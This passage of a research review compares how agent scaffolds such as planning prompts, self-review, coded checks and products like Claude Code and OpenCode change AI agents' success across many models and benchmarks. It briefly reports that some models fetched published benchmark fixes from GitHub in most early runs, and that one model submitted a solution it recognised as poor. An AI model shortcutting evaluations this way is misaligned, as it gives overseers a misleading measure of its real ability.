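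The stronger models still benefited from planning. When the feedback came as a summary, adding a planning step improved the results of every model Chong and colleagues tested. A plan based on feedback for a different program hurt the results of all of them, so the content of the plan affected even the strong models.

### Planning combined with other aids

Developers usually combine planning with other components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Planning was only an instruction to break the task into subgoals. The main experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 GSM8K word problems.

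Liu used the results for every combination to calculate each component's Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the score changes when the component joins each possible set of the others. On HotpotQA, which was scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer, tool use had a value of +0.177 and planning had a value of −0.029. On GSM8K, planning lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

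Half of the combinations behind these averages had no tools. Those agents also lacked the normal way to submit an answer, so many scored close to zero whatever other components they had. The comparisons in ten repeated runs on HotpotQA are more useful. Adding planning to tool use alone made little difference (0.233 without planning and 0.222 with it). Planning did the most harm when the prompt was already crowded. Adding it to an agent that also had structured reasoning and reflection lowered the score from 0.220 to 0.170.

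The harm seemed to fade with stronger models. On the 8B model, the agent with all five components scored far below the best smaller combination. The gap was smaller on a 70B model, though that result comes from a single run and was not statistically significant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, combinations ranging from tool use alone to all five components scored almost the same, between 0.395 and 0.398.

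Liu's result is nearly the reverse of what Fan and colleagues found. Their weakest model did better with planning, while the small Llama model in Liu's main experiment did worse with it. In both experiments, planning hardly affected the strongest models. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Liu's agents had at most four steps, so they had little opportunity to abandon a long job, and they could write only 256 tokens per step, some of which went to the written plan. Liu also notes that planning and memory may have different effects on longer tasks. The two experiments suggest that a plan helps a weak model only when the task is long enough for the model to fail in a way that a plan prevents.

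Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, tested a much fuller scaffold on longer tasks. They generated desktop computer tasks by joining simple subtasks, from one at level 1 to six at level 6, and had agents attempt 50 tasks at each level. They compared models on their own with models in Agent S3, a scaffold that adds explicit planning, reasoning about tools and checks on intermediate steps. The scaffold roughly doubled success at level 1 for the two weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-4.1 on its own completed no tasks above level 3, but with the scaffold it completed 10% of the level 6 tasks.

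With the same scaffold, the stronger GPT-5.1 reached 62% at level 1 and 14% at level 6. Xie and colleagues describe the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 as the highest overall, but do not say how much the scaffold added for either model. Their test therefore shows that planning and checking together helped two weaker models, but not whether they help stronger models less. An earlier version of the scaffold with a simpler self-check gave similar improvements, which suggests that the more elaborate checks did not produce most of the gain.

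### Planning inside the model's reasoning

Reasoning models may plan without being prompted to by a scaffold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) excluded such models from its experiments because they "internalise part of what these methods externalise". This is an assumption that the experiments did not test. Studies of prompts give more direct evidence.

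Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, the problems on which chain-of-thought prompting became well known. They gave the models the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", or the question after worked examples from the dataset. Only Mathstral was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning.

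| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The instruction to think step by step raised Llama's score by 14 points and Mathstral's and Qwen's by about 2 points each. Llama's greater room to improve explains only part of this difference, since its gain was also the largest in log-odds, at 0.75 compared with 0.18 for Mathstral and 0.25 for Qwen. Llama sometimes gave an answer first and then tried to justify it, while Mathstral worked through the problem without being asked. The worked examples helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a model like Mathstral by making it imitate someone else's style and format.

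The models gave single answers to school problems and had about the same number of parameters, so the result is better evidence of the effect of training than of general strength. It shows that a prompt can stop helping once a model has learned the behaviour the prompt was meant to produce. Fan and colleagues report that a 2026 study of software work by Guoqing Wang and others likewise found some prompting strategies to be less useful, or even harmful, for stronger models.

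Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested whether an external plan adds anything once a model reasons at length. They used 1,040 questions about formal planning problems, in which exact rules define what each action requires and changes. The models answered directly, reasoned in their thinking mode first, or worked as agents with a scratchpad. The scratchpad was both a plan and a record, with four files for states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. For seven of the eight models that could run the agent properly, all with 27 billion parameters or fewer, the scratchpad gave no overall improvement over reasoning.

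Huang and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which planning depends on two abilities. The first is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second is working out which situations can be reached and which steps every solution must include. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the chances on each, so a language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 18% of the time. The first ability improved with model size and with reasoning, but the second hardly improved with either. The scratchpad was designed to support this second kind of work, yet it tended to lower that ability.

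Further experiments tested why the scratchpad failed. When Qwen3.5-27B was given a complete and correct list of reachable states, its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9%, with reasoning alone, to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or searched it incorrectly. A false list supporting the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.8 points compared with the same prompt without a list. The model could use a good record of the search but could not reliably produce one. The scratchpad failed these models as a complement to search skill would, because its value depended on a skill they lacked. A model that could carry out the search correctly might gain from the same four files.

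## Experiments in which stronger models gained more

Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, which is what we would expect if scaffolds mostly substitute for ability. Starace tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones.

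### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times under each of three scaffolds. One was the ordinary ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one call to the model writes a short plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third judges whether the answer needs more work. If it does, the planner revises the plan. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a detailed plan once, without tools, and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model plays every role.

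The table shows success rates at each level, leaving out runs that a software error on Anthropic's side had cut short.

| Model | ReAct, Level 1 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 1 | Planner-then-executor, Level 1 | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
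| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace measured sensitivity as the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. At Level 1 the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus has the largest, rising from 56% with ReAct to 84% with planner-actor-rater. GPT-5.5's score barely changes with the scaffold at either level. Starace used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally, and concluded that the predicted direction was wrong.

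However, the gap can come from a scaffold helping or hurting. Haiku's 25-point gap at Level 1 is nearly all harm, because planner-then-executor halved its success rate while planner-actor-rater raised it only 2 points above ReAct. Sonnet, the middle Claude model, gained the most over ReAct at Level 1, about 13 points from either structured scaffold, and Opus gained almost nothing.

At Level 2, planner-actor-rater added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The gain also increases from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus when measured in log-odds (0.81, 0.97 and 1.40) or as the share of failures removed (28%, 46% and 63%).

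Starace offers two explanations and says the data are not enough to choose between them. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused when the task is hard, or strong models may have more room to improve at Level 2. Limited room to improve probably doesn't fully explain why Opus gained nothing at Level 1, where it failed 17% of attempts with ReAct. If planner-actor-rater had removed 63% of those failures, Opus would have scored about 94%, but it scored 81%.

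With ReAct, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two models from outside the Claude family, did much better than Opus at Level 2, but planner-actor-rater added only 2 and 6 points to their scores. From the lowest ReAct score to the highest, the five models gained 19, 22, 28, 6 and 2 points, so the gain seems to rise with strength and then fall. This ordering is biased, though, because a model that happens to work badly with ReAct will look both weaker and easier to improve. Starace attributes the difference in gains to model family instead, but two non-Claude models are too few to show whether family or strength explains it.

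### Three flaws in the comparison

Starace used an existing ReAct agent that came with a web browser tool, while both structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor. The 28-point gain for Opus therefore combines the effects of planning, review and tools. With ReAct, Opus scored less than 4 points above Sonnet at Level 2, so the browser may have lowered Opus's score.

Only the two structured scaffolds, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor, had the same tools, which makes them a clean comparison. At Level 2, planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. The choice of scaffold therefore mattered less for stronger Claude models, as Starace had predicted. But both scaffolds include a written plan, so the comparison measures the benefit of reviewing and revising over planning once. Haiku seems to have needed the chance to revise,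 while Sonnet and Opus did almost as well with their first plan. Gemini did 11 points better when it planned only once.

The software error ended 314 runs, all by Claude models using the structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures cuts the Level 2 gap for Opus from 28 points to 14 and leaves no steady trend across the Claude models at either level. Excluding them probably overstates how well the structured scaffolds performed, because the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long history, and long runs are more likely on hard questions.

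Opus gained at least 14 points from planner-actor-rater (if all the lost runs would have failed) and at most 31 (if all would have succeeded). Either gain is large, but it is less certain that Opus gained the most. If the lost runs count as failures, Haiku gained 11 points, Sonnet 10 and Opus 14, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

Starace had planned to leave reasoning mode on but turned it off for every model because it made costs unpredictable. This keeps the scaffolds comparable, but it may also have removed internal planning that would have made an external plan redundant. With reasoning off, a separate planning call gives a model a chance to think before it acts. The model with the best unused reasoning could benefit most, so gains would rise with strength for a reason that does not apply in normal use, when reasoning is on. Starace's results count against the view that strong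 models never need help with planning, but they do not show whether a strong model needs a written plan when it can reason first.

### Coded checks and self-review

*Harness-Zero* allows a more direct comparison between a scaffold that supplies judgement and one that relies on the model's own. The test was a chemistry task in which the agent gets a molecule and must work out which molecules react to produce it. The researchers built a coded scaffold with a library of known reactions for proposing answers, software for checking them, a rule that rejects answers with missing atoms, and written advice based on past failures.

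The alternative was self-review, in which a second copy of the model could rewrite each step. The reviewer had either no guidance or guidance adapted from the coded scaffold. The table shows *Harness-Zero*'s success rates on 100 tasks, with models ordered from strongest to weakest.

| Model | Simple loop | Coded scaffold | Self-review without guidance | Self-review with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
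| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% | 53% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% | 30% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16% | 48% | 12% | 36% |

The coded scaffold behaved like a substitute for model strength. It added 16 points for the strongest model, 25 for each of the two DeepSeek models and 32 for the weakest. Stronger models also gained less in log-odds, but the scaffold removed a similar share of failures for every model (32% to 38%).

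Guided self-review added 17, 29, 24 and 20 points in the same order, so the two middle models gained most. For the weakest model, it was much better than the simple loop but 12 points worse than the coded scaffold. For the other three models, guided self-review and the coded scaffold scored within 4 points of each other.

Without guidance, self-review lowered the weakest model's success from 16% to 12%, a difference of four tasks in a single run that could easily be due to chance. Even the 12-point difference between code and guided review is less than two standard errors. But both results have a plausible explanation, because the weakest model's reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it checked and the researchers judged its edits harmful overall.

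A coded check returns the same result whichever model is running, so a weak model benefits as long as it can use the tool and respond to the result. Self-review helps only if the model can recognise a bad step and write a better one. The skill a scaffold requires also depends on what the reviewer can do. Starace's rater could only accept an answer or send it back with a reason, and this scaffold helped Haiku at Level 2. Rejecting a wrong answer is probably easier than rewriting the steps that led to it, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

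The kind of help also matters, because a strong model may no longer need reminders about procedure but still lack facts that a scaffold can supply. *Harness-Zero* also tested coded scaffolds on spreadsheets and on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps. These scaffolds mostly encode working habits, such as inspecting a file before editing it. On spreadsheets, the scaffold added 8 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B and only 1 point each for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. On AppWorld, it added 21 points for the small model and 16 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2 points from a starting score of 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained substantially only in chemistry, where the scaffold provided specialist knowledge and tools.

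### Larger software tasks

The shrinking gains reported in *Beyond the Model* were on 300 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The paper compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a much more complex coding scaffold, on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On the bug-repair tasks, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. The pattern was different among the DeepSeek models, where the advantage was small for R1, larger for the intermediate models and almost zero for V4-Pro (34.3% compared with 33.7%). The researchers suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex scaffold, and that a strong enough model can solve many of the tasks without one.

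The results on larger jobs look more like those of a complement, which helps stronger models more. In ProgramBench, the agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like a reference program it can run. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, and weaker models did not gain more than stronger ones. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code repositories to complete practical jobs, models also began to benefit only above a certain strength. That threshold is imprecise because the benchmark has only 54 tasks.

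The researchers then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time for the strongest model in each family, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On ProgramBench, a to-do list helped both models only slightly. File tools added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Specialised subagents, separate model calls for jobs such as comparing the new program with the original, added 5.9 and 4.5 points respectively. The fuller scaffold therefore helped these strong models mainly through its tools and checks.

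A fuller scaffold helped Qwen3.7-Max recreate `jq`, a command-line program for processing data. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ran 133 small experiments on the original but still missed much of the program's behavior, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With all the added components, it ran 43 experiments and its version passed 68%.

Training may also explain why results differed between bug repair and larger jobs. The researchers note that developers have focused heavily on bug-repair tasks in recent years, so newer models may have practiced them specifically. If so, the gains on bug repair shrank partly because the models were familiar with the task, and gains on ProgramBench could shrink too once models train on similar work. Reasoning was also turned off in these experiments, so, as with Starace's results, an external aid may have replaced thinking that the models would normally do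 themselves.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that procedures written specifically for the interactive environments of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark brought further gains even with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model. This shows that the model still benefits from such help, but not that it gains more than weaker models do.

However, models with room to improve do not always gain. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave five coding models information from earlier bug fixes. A short summary of a related fix added between 1 and 4 points for the three weaker models, but Claude Opus 4.8 solved 47.5% of tasks without the memory system and only 39.4% with it. Each figure comes from one run on 99 tasks. In *MAPLE* (2026), a scaffold that saved lessons from earlier phone tasks helped four lighter models on MobileWorld, a set of long and sometimes ambiguous tasks. It did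 not help Opus 4.8 on MobileWorld, but it did on AndroidWorld, an easier set. The researchers suggest that on the harder tasks, fixed guidance kept strong models from the trial and error they normally use to recover from mistakes.

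## Comparisons of whole scaffolds around the same model

Developers who need a coding agent usually choose a finished product, such as Claude Code, OpenCode or OpenAI's Codex. Each combines long instructions, tools and context management, often with a to-do list. To compare whole scaffolds, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed, replace everything around the model, and measure success and cost.

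Comparing whole scaffolds around the same model cannot isolate the effect of any one part. Even when two scaffolds tie, a plan may be helping while a cluttered prompt offsets the gain. But a tie means that the extra aids together, as packaged, do not raise the success rate.

### Swapping the scaffold or just running it again

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used the variation between reruns of the same set-up as a baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They repeated runs for every model, and for five of the models they did so in all three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for files and compact a long history automatically. Mini-SWE-agent has no separate file tools and doesn't compact its history, and a run ends if the history overflows the context window. The instructions and tool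 descriptions sent with every step take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which annotators had estimated would take an hour or more, and four models also attempted 447 easier ones. Liu and Han cut off internet access because in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

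On the hard tasks, rerunning the same set-up changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Agents also edited about the same files after a scaffold swap as after a rerun. No scaffold seemed to have its own set of tasks that it reliably solved. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at the 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each of the two rounds of runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 cases, and the successful scaffold changed in 7.

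Even if swapping scaffolds changes outcomes no more often than rerunning the same one, one scaffold may still be better, because the changes in a rerun mostly cancel out, while those in a swap could all favour one scaffold. With only 45 tasks, Liu and Han would have detected a true difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time. The larger set can usually reveal a difference of about 5 points. The table shows how the two fuller scaffolds compared with mini-SWE-agent on that set.

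| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code's difference | OpenCode's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | −1.8 points | −4.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | −1.4 points | −9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | +1.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | +2.0 points | +0.3 points |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), so its extra tools, instructions and context management added almost nothing to the average success rate on bug repair.

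Both fuller scaffolds did worse than mini-SWE-agent with the two weaker models and slightly better with the two stronger ones. This pattern would be expected if fuller scaffolds helped stronger models more. *Beyond the Model* found the reverse on other bug-repair tasks, where OpenCode's advantage shrank as models got stronger. However, none of the Claude Code differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Opus 5.5 may also do well in Claude Code because Anthropic makes both.

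The Opus 5.5 results on the hard tasks show no such advantage. The model solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. It failed about a fifth of these tasks, so a better scaffold had room to help. On the larger set, Claude Code's 2-point lead would amount to 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures, but the 90% interval for the lead runs from nearly 0 to 4 points. The older Claude Opus 5 also solved almost the same number of hard tasks with two Claude Code releases a year apart.

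### Exceptions and costs

Liu and Han found two larger effects, one against OpenCode and one in its favor. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds. The likely cause was a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply was cut off, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended at that point, 33 of them in failure. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent, a lead of 14 points. On the larger set, the same model did about equally well with both of these scaffolds.

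Compaction kept some runs going but led to few additional solved tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, 11 of the 45 attempts at hard tasks overflowed the context window, while the other scaffolds lost at most one attempt that way. Most of the overflows were on tasks the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

Liu and Han also turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks. Its success rate fell by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points with the fuller scaffolds. A fuller scaffold may replace some of a model's own reasoning, as Starace's results on GAIA also suggested. But the 11-point drop is only five tasks, and reruns of this model in mini-SWE-agent differed by two tasks.

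For some models, cost varied far more between scaffolds than success did. On the hard tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. For Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Smaller scaffolds did not always cost less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest scaffold, and 104 in Claude Code. Because each step resends the growing history, it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that, for two other models, token costs differed 40-fold between scaffolds while success differed by at most 8 points.

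### Specialised products against general scaffolds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model can complete about half the time. In February 2026 it tested whether Claude Code and Codex lengthen the time horizons of their makers' models. Both products tell the model to use to-do lists on long tasks. METR compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's Triframe scaffold for GPT-5. Before each action in Triframe, one call to the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. This process is more elaborate than a minimal scaffold, so the GPT-5 test doesn't show how Codex compares with a minimal one.

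METR resampled its data many times and recalculated the time horizons each time, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One possible reason Claude Code didn't pull ahead was the token limit, since Opus 4.5's results were still improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens. When METR raised the limit to 32 million, the preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed.

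METR also read some of the transcripts. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may be strongly inclined to tick items off a list and reluctant to untick them. One run cannot show how often this happens, but it shows how a list could hold back a capable model, which can tick off a step as finished even if its approach was wrong.

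These products may do better in normal use, when a person checks on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also describes its connections to both products as rough, and it did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex.

A test on private tasks gave similar results for newer models. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared model makers' own scaffolds with deepagents, which works with models from several companies. Each comparison used 80 coding tasks, with two attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The test could have missed a moderate difference, because the intervals for the differences reached up to 10 points from zero.

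The near-tie for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on 61 tasks from software repositories and 24 points ahead on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. If the pattern repeats, an average over mixed tasks could hide real effects of a scaffold.

### Studies that found large gaps

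Other comparisons found much bigger differences between scaffolds. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three models in seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 bug reports, three times each. Success ranged from 38.5% to 62.8% for Qwen 3.6-flash, from 62.9% to 73.1% for GLM 5.1 and from 71.5% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent, a very cheap scaffold, did worst with every model. Excluding GenericAgent and an automatically improved version of it shrinks the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 24 to 10 points for Qwen, from 10 to 4 for GLM and from 10 to 6 for DeepSeek.

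These gaps depend partly on how well each scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with two versions of the adapter that connects OpenClaw to the benchmark. The agent solved 19.3% of tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its patch as text, and a wrong line number could make the patch unusable. The benchmark could not apply 69.1% of these patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark software identified the changes.

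The adapter made a 52-point difference with the same model and scaffold. All seven scaffolds had full adapters in the main comparison, so missing edits do not explain the 24-point gap there. But each scaffold still needed its own connecting code, and problems in that code would have made the scaffold itself look worse.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested seven scaffolds on everyday work with files, records and databases. Agents earned credit for each part of a task they completed. On 274 general tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5 to 10 points for nine of the ten models. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. In Goose, the Qwen model kept calling file-reading tools that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the shell.

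Context management caused some of the failures. In 38 of the 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot that the researchers inspected, the scaffold replaced tool output with a short notice before the model had seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model on average, also did worst in Nanobot, with 66.5 points. Its scores in the other six scaffolds were within about 3 points of each other. Many of the largest gaps in these two studies therefore come from scaffolds that work badly with a model, and are weak evidence of how much a well-made plan or memory would add.

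Gaps on public leaderboards are even harder to interpret. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* notes that GPT-5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 range from 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% with Codex. These are separate submissions, so other settings may differ too.

### Whether the gaps shrink for stronger models

In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. The rank correlation was −0.76 across the ten models, and −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. But part of this correlation arises because one bad scaffold lowers a model's average and increases its variation between scaffolds. Ranking the models by their best score instead weakens the correlation to about −0.55, which could be chance with only ten models. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 9 percentage points between scaffolds.

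*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, found nearly the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, a gap of 22.5 points. The gap was 12.7 points for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and less than 1 point for GLM-5.1. Opus 4.8 did best in its own maker's scaffold and worst in a competitor's, so a model's familiarity with the tools may matter more here than its strength.

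*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, also shows no consistent trend. It ran five models in four scaffolds on general computer tasks (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI) and hard command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 4). The table gives each model's lowest and highest scores across the scaffolds, with the gap in brackets. It lists the models from highest to lowest average score on Terminal-Bench 4.

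| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 to 66.4 (5) | 49.0 to 58.5 (9) | 49.2 to 60.3 (11) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.2 to 65.4 (7) | 43.5 to 53.1 (10) | 30.2 to 57.1 (27) |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.6 to 63.0 (9) | 46.1 to 51.7 (6) | 31.7 to 42.9 (11) |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 to 64.4 (14) | 39.2 to 54.9 (16) | 11.1 to 28.6 (17) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.9 to 62.6 (11) | 40.9 to 51.2 (10) | 3.2 to 9.5 (6) |

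On TUA-Bench, the gaps between scaffolds are smaller for the stronger models. On Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5 has by far the largest gap in points. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest, but it solved so few tasks that its scores could not differ much. In log-odds, the gaps for Opus 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost equal, at 1.13 to 1.17, while those for GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 are less than half as large.

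Li and colleagues' version of Terminal-Bench 4 has only 63 tasks, and they ran each one once. If results varied as much between reruns as they did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, four equally good scaffolds would typically show a gap of 6 or 7 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 27-point gap, but it could account for much of the 11-point gaps.

The transcripts suggest that a model's particular habits matter more than its general strength. The PI scaffold puts no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the whole run. GPT-6 Astra often set its own limits, and on Terminal-Bench 4 it did best in PI, which has only four tools. Kimi K3 often made malformed tool calls, and it did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues had switched off planning and persistent memory in openJiuwen, so neither can explain why Kimi did best there.

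Gundlach and colleagues found that, after adjusting for cost and benchmark in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. They did not test whether scaffold effects shrink as models get stronger. A scaffold that debugs its own code helped every model on a science benchmark, but changing the scaffold on GAIA helped some models and hurt others. Most of these scaffolds were designed for a single benchmark, which may be why the effects are larger than those Liu and Han found between general coding products.

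### Headroom and the newest models

*AI4AI at Test-Time* suggests that a weaker model may gain more because it starts with more failures to fix. Strong models acted as builders, writing scaffolds to help two weaker models answer questions about what characters in a story know and want. With the same five builders, average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 76.1% to 87.1% for the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. The stronger model gained less than half as many percentage points, but the scaffolds removed a similar share of failures, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini-3.5-flash.

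Across the individual tests, the measured gain and the headroom had a correlation of 0.75, partly because a lower starting score automatically increases both. BigToM gives a better comparison because both models started at about 50%. The scaffolds added 39 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 42 for Gemini-3.5-flash, so the stronger model gained just as much when it had as much room to improve. However, the scaffolds answered most BigToM questions with ordinary code, which works equally well around any model. On two tests where Gemini-3.5-flash already scored above 80%, the scaffolds lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

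In data from Ramp, a business software company, the newest models come closest to the predicted pattern. Ramp ran coding agents both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three models that lost most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost least or gained. The index in the table is a general measure of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

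| Model | Index | Maker's scaffold | Shell only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 points |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 points |

Across all 13 models in Ramp's test, the stronger ones tended to lose less, but the trend explains only about 30% of the variation and has a p-value of 0.051. Even Fable 5.2 failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so a lack of headroom does not explain the trend. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index but lost very different amounts, so strength cannot be the only factor. The two strongest models in the table both come from Anthropic, so how a company trains its models may also matter.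 For Opus 5.5, the shell-only scaffold was ahead in Ramp's results, but Claude Code was slightly ahead in Liu and Han's.

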